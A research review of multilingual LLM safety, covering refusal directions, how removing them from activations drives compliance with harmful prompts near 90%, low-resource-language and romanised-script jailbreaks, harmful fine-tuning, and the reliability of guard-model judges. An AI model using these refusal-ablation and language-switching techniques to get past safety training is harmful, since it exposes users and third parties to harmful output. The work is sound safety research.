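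These experiments give causal evidence that languages share neurons involved in refusing, but they do not show that harmful fine-tuning works by damaging those neurons. Testing that would require comparing the neurons before and after an attack, then restoring them to see whether refusals came back.

### One direction for refusing in many languages

If a model spreads refusal over many neurons, individual neurons may be the wrong unit to study. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations controls much of its tendency to refuse in English. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same direction works in other languages.

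They calculated a refusal direction, r, much as Hawkins and colleagues calculated their safety direction, by subtracting the average activations on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. They used 128 prompts of each kind and calculated one candidate for r at each of several token positions just after the user's request, in every layer. They then removed each candidate from the model's activations and measured how much less likely the model became to begin its answer with a typical refusal word, such as "Sorry". After excluding candidates that disturbed the model's other predictions too much, they kept the one with the largest effect.

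Removing a direction means subtracting the part of the activations x that lies along it:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x)

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Suppose a model had only two activations, x = (2, 1), and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The amount of x along r̂ is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from x leaves (0.8, −0.6). This removes the part of x along r̂ and keeps the part at right angles to it. Wang and colleagues did this subtraction at every layer and token. To encourage refusals instead, they added a multiple of r̂ to the activations at one layer.

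The test set had 572 harmful prompts, translated from English into 13 other languages. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of them in English and 3.5% in German, but with 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Removing the English direction sharply raised compliance in every language where the model normally refused. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, bringing compliance close to or above 90% in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

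Adding a direction from English, German or Thai had the opposite effect and brought compliance close to zero in most languages. The main exception was Yoruba, where adding the English direction to Gemma-2 lowered compliance only from 58% to 28%. Transfer is also limited in languages where a model rarely refuses, as *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found with Bashkir and Tajik.

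The interventions show that a direction calculated in one language controls refusals in another. This may be because the directions from different languages were nearly parallel. This geometric evidence shows only similarity, but it is consistent with the intervention results.

Even with a shared direction, a model can still recognise harm less well in some languages. Wang and colleagues measured how cleanly harmful and harmless prompts separated into two clusters, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation. Llama-3.1 scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German, though it refused reliably in both. Prompts that got past the model's refusals lay between the two clusters. In a language where harmful prompts already lie close to harmless ones, a smaller change from fine-tuning could stop the model refusing, which may be why the same training does more damage in some languages than in others.

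### Recognising harm and writing the refusal

*Minionese* (2026) summarises later research in which refusal depends on several directions rather than one, and in which a model represents a request's harmfulness separately from refusal. A model may therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply. Cao and colleagues saw this pattern in their fine-tuned English models.

Recognition seems to be the more widely shared part. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that a harmfulness direction calculated from high-resource languages could pick out harmful prompts in all 23 languages tested, and that removing it reduced refusals. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) reports similar results for Sarvam-30B, an Indian-language model larger than most in this research. Its harm directions in English and Indian languages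 were almost parallel partway through the network, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical. Steering the model along the harm direction changed whether it refused.

However, the change that produced the refusal's wording came later in the network and was unrelated to the harm direction. Kompella and Mahajan trace this change to a separate group of components that build up the refusal as the model writes. If fine-tuning disrupted a later step that many languages share, it could therefore disable refusals in all of them without affecting the model's ability to recognise harm.

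### What fine-tuning does to the shared direction

Most of these interventions used models that nobody had fine-tuned to be less safe. Nikkumbh and colleagues examined the refusal direction after harmless fine-tuning in English, Korean and Chinese. Korean and English prompts had both moved about 3.5 units along the original model's refusal direction, with a difference of 0.08. Yet the share of answers flagged by the guard rose by 12.7 points in Korean and hardly at all in English.

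One would expect an equal shift if the training acted on something both languages use. The unequal outcome may depend on what the model does once it stops refusing, since refusals had fallen in English as well. It could also depend partly on how close each language's prompts were to the point where the model stops refusing, but the experiment did not test this.

Adding the refusal direction back to the fine-tuned model lowered the Korean flagged rate from 21.2% to 1.2% on a subset of 80 prompts, but it also made the model refuse 25% of harmless requests. Pushing any model hard enough towards refusal should reduce harmful answers, so the recovery does not prove that fine-tuning damaged the model along this direction. Nikkumbh and colleagues write of these and related measurements that "None of this shows a mechanism".

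Some results do not fit a single shared mechanism. When Hawkins and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on harmless Hindi data, it complied with more harmful requests in English and fewer in Hindi. If both languages relied on exactly the same mechanism, compliance should have changed in the same direction in both. The model may have lost some of its ability in Hindi, but the difference could also arise if each language relies partly on its own mechanisms. Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that the mechanisms are only partly shared, because switching off all of a language's safety neurons did far more damage than switching off only those it shared with English.

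## Are low-resource languages more fragile?

Before fine-tuning, refusals are usually weaker in low-resource languages than in English, at least in the open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that provide most of the evidence. There is no good evidence that these languages also lose more safety when a model is fine-tuned, or that fine-tuning in them does more damage to safety in other languages, and some results suggest the opposite. People often confuse these two claims with the finding about weaker refusals.

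### Do they start out less safe?

Early work on GPT-4 found a very large gap. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, machine-translated harmful English prompts into nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages. They translated GPT-4's replies back into English and had GPT-4 sort them into harmful, harmless and irrelevant. From these counts they calculated two rates:

harmful rate = harmful / (harmful + harmless)

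following rate = 1 − irrelevant / all replies

The harmful rate is the share of relevant replies that were harmful. In high-resource languages it was at most 2%, and at least 98% of replies were relevant. In low-resource languages the harmful rate ranged from 25% in Halh Mongolian to 38% in Igbo, and the share of relevant replies ranged from 65% in Kamba to 82% in Armenian. Igbo's 38% therefore amounts to about 27% of all prompts.

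The team then tested whether safety training could remove the gap in Llama-2-7B. They began with the pre-trained version, which had no safety training, and translated a well-known English safety dataset into five high-resource and five low-resource languages. They used the translations for supervised fine-tuning and then for RLHF. These were the harmful rates:

| Version of Llama-2-7B | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap in points |
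|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| After RLHF on top of that | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 |

The pre-trained model was almost equally unsafe in high-resource and low-resource languages. The gap opened during safety training, which helped the high-resource languages far more. RLHF had little chance of helping the low-resource languages, because the model judging the answers picked the better of two only 49.4% of the time in those languages, no better than chance. Fine-tuning on safety data in a single low-resource language brought little benefit to any language.

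Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to pre-training, in which the model sees too little text in these languages to learn from later safety data. Their most direct test only partly supports this. When they repeated the supervised fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pre-training, the harmful rate fell by 2.4 points in both groups, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. Data quality may also have contributed, since the team balanced the amount of training data across languages but used the same machine translator for Hausa as for Spanish. The pre-trained model gave relevant replies to only a quarter to a third of the prompts, so the rates in the first row are based on a minority of its answers.

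These results come from the models of their time and may not hold for newer ones. Safety training can also improve safety in less-resourced languages. For example, training the regional model Sailor2 in formal Indonesian also made its answers safer in Javanese and Sundanese.

The gap itself has outlived Llama 2. Aziz, Hanif and Koto, in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, gave three models 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each of 23 languages, which they grouped by share of Common Crawl. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts each model refused, followed by the percentage of harmless ones:

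| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5 / 0.4 | 97.9 / 2.0 | 92.7 / 0.4 |
| Average of 10 high-resource | 85.6 / 0.9 | 94.5 / 1.7 | 83.5 / 0.6 |
| Average of 7 medium-resource | 74.4 / 2.5 | 92.5 / 1.6 | 69.8 / 1.1 |
| Average of 6 low-resource | 28.8 / 13.5 | 70.3 / 10.1 | 32.5 / 5.9 |
| Swahili | 22.9 / 9.0 | 86.2 / 1.0 | 38.6 / 0.8 |
| Amharic | 4.4 / 5.4 | 72.7 / 14.4 | 9.8 / 7.0 |
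| Yoruba | 43.5 / 39.8 | 66.6 / 30.4 | 20.8 / 9.8 |

All three models refused much less in the low-resource group, but the drop from the high-resource average was 24 points in Gemma and 57 in Qwen. Gemma refused nearly as often in Swahili as in Japanese (89.7%). Llama refused only 57.0% of the harmful prompts in Japanese, a high-resource language, and 67.0% in Hindi, a medium-resource one. The amount of online text in a language therefore predicts refusal rates only roughly, and much depends on how the developer trained the model.

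The script a prompt is written in also affects whether a model refuses it. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra tested harmful prompts in 18 languages and also rewrote them in a different alphabet. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 15% of the Hindi prompts in ordinary Hindi script and 99% of them in Latin letters, which many Hindi speakers use when they type. It also failed to refuse 97% of the Chinese prompts in Latin letters. A language with plenty of text can evidently be as vulnerable as Yoruba when people write it in an unexpected script.

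### How weak ability can pass for safety

All these figures depend on what the researchers counted. To give a harmful answer, a model must not refuse and must be able to write something usable.

P(harmful answer) = P(no refusal) × P(usable harmful answer, given no refusal)

A test that counts harmful answers can make a language the model barely knows look far more robust than English, even when fine-tuning reduces refusals equally in both. Suppose refusals fall by 30 points in each language, from 90% to 60% in English and from 50% to 20% in the weaker language. If the model writes a usable harmful answer 90% of the time when it doesn't refuse in English, harmful answers rise from 9% to 36%. If it manages this only 20% of the time in the weaker language, they rise from 10% to 16%.

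Real models show a similar pattern. Before any fine-tuning, Tiny Aya refused far fewer harmful prompts in Swahili than in English, yet the guard flagged slightly fewer of its Swahili answers. The small models that Hawkins and colleagues tested also usually fulfilled fewer harmful requests in other languages than in English before fine-tuning. The rates of harmful answers alone would make English look like the less safe language.

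Poor comprehension can also produce refusals. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful prompts in Yoruba, compared with 22.9% in Swahili, but it refused almost as many harmless Yoruba prompts, so its refusals in Yoruba barely depended on whether a prompt was harmful. In Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba, the three models in the table scored between 23% and 35% on a four-option exam, where guessing would give 25%.

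Counting every reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack can overstate how much harmful content a model produces. By that rule, Llama-3.1-8B failed on 100% of the Yoruba prompts in *Minionese*. *Minionese* filtered out replies that were very short or in the wrong language, but not fluent replies that missed the point of the request, so some of the replies it counted are probably useless. There is strong evidence that models refuse less in low-resource languages, but it is less certain how much more usable harmful content they produce. The GPT-4 results, which exclude irrelevant replies, show that they can produce more.

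### Does the model miss the harm, or fail to act on it?

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised it and answered anyway. The first problem requires the model to learn more of the language, while the second may require only an adjustment. Aziz and colleagues argue that models recognise the harm but fail to act on it. Ifebi and colleagues find that recognition itself breaks down in the languages with the least data.

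Aziz and colleagues calculated a harm direction v from activations on harmful and harmless prompts in the ten high-resource languages. They then scored each prompt x in the other languages by how far its activations h(x) at one middle layer pointed along v:

s(x) = h(x) · v

They summarised the scores with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in all of them, including those where the model seldom refused. The model therefore still encoded which prompts were harmful. This information was tied to refusal, since removing v at the right layer almost eliminated refusals in Qwen's high-resource languages and cut them to below 15% in the other two models.

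Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average in all three models, which can stop a model from refusing them even when their scores are still separate from those of harmless prompts. For example, if a model refuses any prompt scoring above 6, and harmful prompts in English score 8 to 12 and harmless ones 0 to 3, it refuses only the harmful ones. If harmful prompts in Swahili score 3 to 5 and harmless ones −2 to 1, the two groups are still perfectly separate and the AUC is 1, but the model refuses nothing. These numbers are invented, and the real scores overlapped more. When the researchers added v to Qwen's activations, its refusals in low-resource languages recovered, but they had to add more of v than in high-resource languages.

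That recovery is weaker evidence than it seems, because adding such a direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In a more informative experiment, the team trained a small classifier to detect the harm signal and added v only when the classifier labelled a prompt harmful. For Qwen in Amharic, the classifier correctly labelled 83.6% of the harmful prompts. But Qwen still failed to refuse 52.1% of all the harmful prompts even though they had been correctly labelled and v had been added. In Gemma, by contrast, 93.7% of the remaining failures were prompts that the classifier had missed. The term "action failures" therefore describes Qwen's failures well, but it is less certain that it fits Gemma's.

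Ifebi and colleagues set a harder test. They paired each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless one of the same structure and length, such as a request for a letter inciting violence and a request for a letter encouraging peace. They then trained a separate probe in each language to tell the two kinds apart by the model's activations. They also calculated a silhouette score for each prompt:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

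Here a is the prompt's average distance from other prompts of its own kind, and b is its average distance from prompts of the other kind. The score is near 1 when the two groups are compact and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap.

For Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, the probes generally reached an AUC of 0.85 or more, although the models often failed to refuse in the same conditions. This agrees with Aziz and colleagues. But the silhouette scores had already begun to fall in these languages, most of all in Swahili. In the lowest group, the probes for Yoruba and Zulu approached chance in the later layers of all three models, and the silhouette scores for Guaraní were around zero or below at every layer.

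The two teams therefore disagree mainly about the languages with the least data. Both tested Yoruba on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but only one found that the models still distinguished harmful prompts well. The choice of prompts may explain this. Aziz and colleagues took their harmless prompts from Alpaca, so a score could separate them from the harmful ones partly by topic or style. The matched pairs prevent this, but they depend heavily on translation. If Google Translate garbles the one phrase that makes a prompt harmful, the two versions become nearly the same, and the model appears unable to recognise harm.

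Aziz and colleagues also took their scores from a middle layer (the tenth in Llama), while the Yoruba and Zulu probes failed in late layers. Both results could be right, because a model may represent the harm in its middle layers and lose that information before it produces the answer.

Ifebi and colleagues also report that the activation patterns that mark harm in the lowest-resource group are almost at right angles to those in English, which would mean that a harm direction found in English could not detect harm in those languages. But with only 770 training prompts and several thousand dimensions, many different probes can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, so two probes can point in different directions even when the model represents harm similarly in both languages. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence on causes is correlational. The case that models detect more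 harm than they act on is fairly strong for languages such as Hindi and Indonesian, but remains open for Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní.

### Refusal directions that transfer by degrees

Ivanova tested whether refusal directions work equally well in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, three languages that earlier research had left out. All three count as low-resource by at least some standards, but they differ widely in resources. Joshi and colleagues place Belarusian in class 3 and Bashkir and Tajik in class 1, below Yoruba, which is in class 2.

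Ivanova calculated a refusal direction from each language in Qwen2.5-14B, removed it from the model's activations, and measured compliance with harmful prompts:

| Test language | Unaltered model | English direction removed | Belarusian removed | Bashkir removed | Tajik removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | 93.2% | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% | 43.9% | 71.9% |
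| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 89.5% | 72.2% | 88.6% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 84.6% | 92.0% |

The raw figures for Bashkir and Tajik are hard to compare with the others, since the unaltered model already complied with around nine prompts in ten. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the remaining room each removal used up:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

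For the English direction tested in Bashkir, this gives (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = 0.81, a large effect even though the rise was under 10 points. The Belarusian direction reached 0.93 in English but only 0.13 in Bashkir. Removing the Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English and made the model comply less in Bashkir.

Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian (Δ = 0.63) and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English. Ivanova's conclusion that directions from strongly misaligned languages do not reliably change refusals in any language is therefore too sweeping for Tajik. Ivanova also describes transfer as a matter of degree, which summarizes the results better.

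Similarly, adding the English direction cut compliance from 24.7% to about 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model refused far more often in both languages, which fits with a failure to act, but it still complied often. Harmful and harmless prompts were also less distinct in Bashkir and Tajik, which supports the view that recognition is weaker too. The silhouette score was 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.085 in Yoruba, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir.

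The Bashkir direction may have performed badly partly because Ivanova took all the directions from the 30th layer, whereas Bashkir's resembled the English one most closely between about the 35th and 40th layers. The experiment also covers just one model, and Ivanova checked the Bashkir translations using knowledge of Russian and Turkish rather than Bashkir.

### Do they lose more safety when a model is fine-tuned?

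The work on harm directions suggests that low-resource languages could be either more or less fragile. Where harmful prompts only just trigger refusals, a small change to the weights could stop them from doing so. But the refusal rate can't fall far in a language where the model already refuses few harmful prompts. Qwen2.5-7B refused 4.4% of them in Amharic, so fine-tuning could have lowered its refusal rate there by at most 4.4 points.

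The cleanest comparison keeps the fine-tuned model the same and changes only the language of the test. Nikkumbh and colleagues did this with Tiny Aya after training it on harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. They tested it in all ten languages of MultiJail. The table gives the changes for which they report figures, with the resource groups that Deng and colleagues used:

| Evaluation language | Resource group | In the training data | Change in guard-flagged rate, in points |
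|---|---|---|---|
| English | high | yes | +0.9 |
| Vietnamese | high | no | +8.1 |
| Chinese | high | yes | +4.4 |
| Korean | medium | yes | +12.7 |
| Thai | medium | no | +11.7 |
| Javanese | low | no | +9.4 |
| Bengali | low | no | +5.6 |
| Swahili | low | no | +0.3 |

The Bengali figure is not strictly comparable with the rest because it comes from a second run in which the model could write longer answers. Even so, the changes do not get larger as a language's resources decrease. The two largest changes are in medium-resource languages, and those in low-resource languages range from almost zero to nearly as large as the change in Thai. Many of the differences between languages are also uncertain. For instance, the interval for the gap between Korean and Javanese runs from −2.3 to +8.7 points.

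The Swahili result is the least trustworthy. Refusals fell almost as much as in Korean, so the models' weak Swahili may be hiding a loss of safety, and the guard was less reliable in Swahili than in the training languages. The researchers translated the Swahili answers the guard had judged safe into English and had it judge them again. With this recheck, 17.9% of the original model's answers were judged harmful, compared with 25.1% to 29.2% for the fine-tuned models. The average rise was nearly 9 percentage points, close to the figure for Javanese. The recheck could only raise the harmful counts, and nobody checked the translations, so the true change could lie anywhere between the first estimate and the second. Nobody had checked the guard's reliability in Thai, Vietnamese, Javanese or Bengali.

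Hawkins and colleagues looked at resource level more directly. For each of their six small models, they divided compliance after fine-tuning by compliance before in each language, and correlated this ratio with the language's class in Joshi's grading. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings match exactly and −1 if one reverses the other. A positive value means that compliance tended to grow more, or fall less, in higher-resource languages. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the ratio and resource level were unrelated.

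| Model | Tested in the fine-tuning language | Tested in English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.70 (p = 0.035) | 0.57 (p = 0.106) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.84 (p = 0.005) | 0.16 (p = 0.689) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.45 (p = 0.224) | 0.40 (p = 0.288) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.23 (p = 0.560) | −0.11 (p = 0.772) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62 (p = 0.078) | 0.24 (p = 0.533) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.31 (p = 0.426) | 0.56 (p = 0.114) |

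When models were tested in the language used for fine-tuning, all six correlations were positive, and two were significant at the 5% level. If low-resource languages lost more safety, the correlations should have been negative. Taken at face value, the table suggests that higher-resource languages are more fragile.

That conclusion would go too far. With twelve independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is about 46%. A standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.004, and even Llama-3.2-1B's 0.005 is slightly too high. Each correlation also rests on only nine languages, so a single unusual language at the low-resource end can create much of it. Irish is the only language below class 3, and its training data had by far the most translation errors. It was also the only language that did not make Gemma-3-1B sharply more compliant.

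Measurement problems may also have lowered the count of harmful answers in Irish and Tagalog. The English classifier relied on translations of the answers, which were accurate 91% to 99% of the time for most languages but only 74% for these two. Hawkins and colleagues argue that a rough translation is usually enough to show whether an answer complies, but some harmful answers may have been too garbled to count. Separately, poor training data may have left the models less able to write a usable answer in Irish, harmful or not.

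Results from harmful fine-tuning provide no more support for the claim that low-resource languages are more fragile. Poppi and colleagues found that Bengali started as the least safe of five languages, yet its violation rate rose less than the English rate in both models. Lost ability may partly explain this smaller rise too, since Qwen-2's exam score in Bengali fell sharply. So far, low-resource languages do not show a consistently larger increase in harmful answers after fine-tuning. It is less clear whether they lose more refusals, because many of the experiments did not count refusals separately.

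### Does training in them do more harm to other languages?

The English column of Hawkins and colleagues' correlations compares models fine-tuned in different languages on the same English test. If fine-tuning in lower-resource languages, such as Yoruba, did more damage to a model's English answers, the correlations would be negative. Five of the six are positive, and none is significant.

This test could easily have missed a real effect. With nine languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 in either direction to be significant. The languages also cover only classes 2 to 5, and one of them is English. The fine-tuned models sometimes answered English prompts in the language they were fine-tuned on. The English classifier may have misclassified those answers, though they were only a small share of the total.

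Individual results do not follow resource level either. In Gemma-3-1B, training on Hindi, a class 4 language, produced the highest compliance in English. Irish training did the least damage in that model, but so many of the Irish examples were faulty that the result is weak evidence about low-resource languages in general. In Nikkumbh and colleagues' single-language runs, Chinese data raised the Korean flagged rate more than English data did, although neither Chinese nor English is a low-resource language.

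The experiments that trained models on raw Hausa, Igbo and Amharic text or on Newari instructions do not establish whether low-resource languages are more fragile, because none included the same amount of training in a high-resource language for comparison.

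## How far can the safety measurements be trusted?

Automatic tests can detect a large loss of safety, but they can misjudge its size by a factor of two. In the most thorough check so far, by Nikkumbh and colleagues, the share of Korean answers flagged by a guard model rose 12.7 points after harmless fine-tuning. Native speakers who read a sample of the answers also found a rise, but only about 40% to 75% as large. Small differences between models or languages are less reliable, because changing the judge, the benchmark or the random seed can produce them.

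### From one answer to a percentage

Suppose researchers want to test a harmful English request in Korean. They translate it, the model answers, and a judge labels the answer, sometimes after another program has translated it back into English. The researchers then use a threshold to determine which labels count as harmful, and average the results over prompts and training runs.

A mistranslated prompt may no longer ask for anything harmful. Nikkumbh and colleagues checked 20 MultiJail prompts and found one Korean and one Chinese version whose meaning had shifted. Hawkins and colleagues used Google Translate for their prompts because language models often refused to translate harmful requests.

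A model's answer depends partly on chance, because most tests let it pick tokens somewhat at random, to a degree set by its temperature. Fraser and colleagues asked the same fine-tuned model twice for abuse aimed at Asian students. It rebuked the user once and wrote the abuse the other time. Researchers also cap the length of answers, which can affect the results. At a cap of 256 tokens, 34% of the original Tiny Aya's Korean answers were cut short, compared with 8% after fine-tuning. Allowing longer answers barely changed the rise in Tiny Aya's flagged rate in Korean (13.2 points instead of 12.7), but it lowered the original Granite model's flagged rate in Korean from 19.2% to 14.4%.

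Researchers disagree about whether to translate answers before judging them. Hawkins and colleagues had to translate them because their judge works in English. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) used GPT-4o to judge the original text because this was more accurate in preliminary tests. Judges can also miss part of an answer. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared two judges on answers in ten African languages, and the project's own judge detected more refusals than the baseline judge. This may be partly because the baseline judge could read less text at once and so missed the end of some inputs.

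The threshold matters because harm varies in degree. Qwen (2025), the Alibaba team behind Qwen3Guard, notes in the guard's technical report that safety policies can interpret a safe-or-unsafe label differently. Qwen3Guard therefore has a middle label, "controversial", which Nikkumbh and colleagues counted as flagged. Counting only "unsafe" reduces the Korean rise to 10 points (from 2.7% to 12.7%).

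Some judges measure compliance and others measure harm, and the two measurements can move in opposite directions. As Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B for more epochs, the share of answers Llama Guard 3 labelled harmful fell, while the compliance rate measured by the SORRY-Bench judge rose overall. An answer can also count as compliance without being harmful. When Fraser and colleagues asked a fine-tuned Llama for political insults to use on a relative, it wrote a vague sentence about the economy. The SORRY-Bench judge counted the request as fulfilled, but a separate tool scored the answer's toxicity at 0.04 out of 1.

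Averaging across languages can hide disagreements between judges. Zhang and colleagues trained models on o1-mini's replies to harmful prompts, then compared GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges of 3,150 answers from Llama-3-8B. Over all ten languages, the shares of answers the two judges labelled unsafe differed by less than 2 percentage points. But in Korean, GPT-4o labelled 34 of about 315 answers unsafe and Claude labelled 49, a gap of nearly 5 points.

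### How often do judges agree with people?

Raw agreement can flatter a judge. If 95% of answers are safe, a judge that calls everything safe agrees with people 95% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Nikkumbh and colleagues labelled 120 answers, 30 in each of four languages, without seeing the guard's verdicts. In Korean, Qwen3Guard agreed with 24 of their 30 labels. Its κ of 0.60 implies a chance agreement of about 50%, since (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. The team required 80% agreement in each language:

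| Judge | English | Korean | Chinese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | at least 80% (κ 0.87) | 24 of 30 (κ 0.60) | at least 80% (κ 0.80) | below 80% (κ 0.49) |
| PolyGuard-Ministral | 11 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 17 of 27 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 22 of 27 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 26 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 22 of 27 |

Qwen3Guard only just met the requirement in Korean, the language of the main finding. With 30 answers, its true agreement there could plausibly be from about 63% to 90%. The Swahili labels are the weakest because nobody on the team reads Swahili, so the team labelled English translations.

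GPT-4o, a common judge in multilingual work, has similar limits. *IndicSafe* (2026) used it to label more than 60,000 answers in South Asian languages and had bilingual readers check 5% of the labels. Agreement was moderate to good, with a κ of about 0.64, but that figure covers all 12 languages, so agreement could still be poor in one of them.

Some published checks are weaker evidence than they seem. Zhang and colleagues report high agreement between people and GPT-4o on 300 answers, of which people called 164 safe and GPT-4o called 150 safe. But these totals don't show how often the two agreed on individual answers. If GPT-4o had wrongly passed 30 answers and wrongly flagged 44, the totals would be the same.

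Checks of this kind are uncommon. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) searched the main archive of language-technology research and found 650 papers that mention language models as judges. Only 33 of these papers used the models as evaluators in multilingual or low-resource work, and most of the 33 relied on a single judge.

### What the Korean readers found

A judge that makes the same mistakes before and after fine-tuning can still measure the change fairly well, but the measurement could be misleading if fine-tuning also changes how often the judge is wrong. To test for this, Nikkumbh and colleagues had people read Korean answers from Tiny Aya without knowing which came from the fine-tuned model. One reader was an author, and the other three, called A, B and C here, were native speakers from outside the team.

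| Reader | Prompts | Marked unsafe, before → after | Guard on the same prompts | Estimated rise over all 291 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author, first sample | 94 | 1 → 5 | 2 → 11 | not estimated |
| Author, second sample | 145 | 5 → 11 | 6 → 18 | not estimated |
| A | 225 | 11 → 28 | 13 → 54 | 6.0 points |
| B | 150 | 26 → 52 | 12 → 53 | 10.4 points |
| C | 150 | 12 → 39 | 12 → 53 | 9.6 points |

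The author's readings came first and detected no significant rise, though the difference was in that direction in both samples. The samples may have been too small to detect one. All three outside readers detected a rise. Their samples were chosen to include every prompt on which the guard's verdict had changed, so the raw counts exaggerate the difference. The last column corrects for this. The guard's estimate for the same training run was a rise of 14.1 points. Reader A's figure is 43% of that, Reader B's is 74% and Reader C's is 68%.

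The hiding was imperfect because the original model's answers were longer, so a reader could sometimes guess which model had written an answer. On 40 English prompts, B and C marked slightly fewer answers unsafe after fine-tuning, which offers some reassurance that they were not simply marking down every answer that looked fine-tuned. B and C agreed with each other only moderately (κ = 0.59), about as well as the guard had agreed with the team's Korean labels. The guard's disagreements with people therefore partly reflect differing views of what counts as harm.

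That problem was worse with IBM's Granite 4.1, where the guard had measured a 21-point rise in Korean. On 150 prompts, the author marked 83 of the original model's answers unsafe and 84 of the fine-tuned model's. The outside readers judged smaller samples. Reader A found no significant rise, but B and C both found one, from 9 to 20 unsafe answers out of 50 for B and from 7 to 15 out of 49 for C. The author had marked 57 of the 100 answers that B and C read as unsafe, roughly two to three times as many as any outside reader. Nikkumbh and colleagues call the Granite rise likely but not established.

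### Subtracting the guard's false alarms

Harmless prompts offer another way to estimate the guard's error. After fine-tuning, the guard flagged 11.1% of Tiny Aya's Korean answers to harmless prompts, up from 5.6%. If all of that increase is false alarms, and false alarms rose equally on harmful prompts, the real rise is:

12.7 − 5.5 = 7.2 points

The 95% interval is 2.0 to 12.4 points. Multiplying the same 12.7 points by the readers' range of 40% to 75% gives about 5 to 9.5 points, so the two methods roughly agree.

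The calculation depends on three assumptions. One is that every extra flag on a harmless prompt is a mistake, but nobody read those answers to check. Some of those flags may be correct, because the XSTest prompts sound dangerous and a model that refuses less may answer some of them poorly.

It also applies the 5.5 points to harmful prompts, where the model still refused about half the time. A guard is unlikely to flag a refusal, so false alarms may have risen less there. The author's first sample gives some direct evidence. Among answers the author considered safe, the guard flagged 1 of 97 before fine-tuning and 6 of 89 after. That rise of nearly 6 points is close to the 5.5, but it comes from only seven flagged answers.

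Finally, subtracting false alarms assumes that the guard caught real harm equally well before and after fine-tuning, but Reader B's marks suggest it did not. Of the answers B considered unsafe, the guard had flagged 9 of 26 from the original model and 45 of 52 from the fine-tuned one. The way the sample was drawn exaggerates this difference. Still, if the guard missed a larger share of the harm in the original model's answers, the baseline was too low, and the subtraction would not correct it.

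The subtraction changes the gap between Korean and English less. Flags on harmless English prompts rose by 3.7 points, so doing the subtraction for both languages shrinks the gap from 11.8 points to about 10.

### Answers that are neither refusals nor compliance

A judge that can only label answers "safe" or "unsafe" has to choose one even when an answer makes no sense. In Cohere Labs' code-mixing project, volunteers wrote harmful prompts that switch between English and Hindi or English and Romanian within a sentence. They based the prompts on recent news so that models were less likely to have seen them in training. Native or near-native speakers then checked the prompts. Tiny Aya sometimes answered in the wrong language, translated the prompt instead of answering it, or made no sense. The team gave these answers a separate label, "confused".

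Before fine-tuning, Tiny Aya refused 66% of the prompts and gave confused answers to about 30%. A test that labeled answers only as harmful or safe would have counted the confused ones as safe and scored the model 96% safe. If the model learned to understand every prompt, its harmful rate could be anywhere from 4%, if it refused all the prompts that now confuse it, to 34%, if it complied with all of them. It refused about 94% of the prompts that didn't confuse it, which suggests that its refusals mostly work when it understands the request. But the prompts that confuse it may also be the ones it would refuse least reliably if it understood them.

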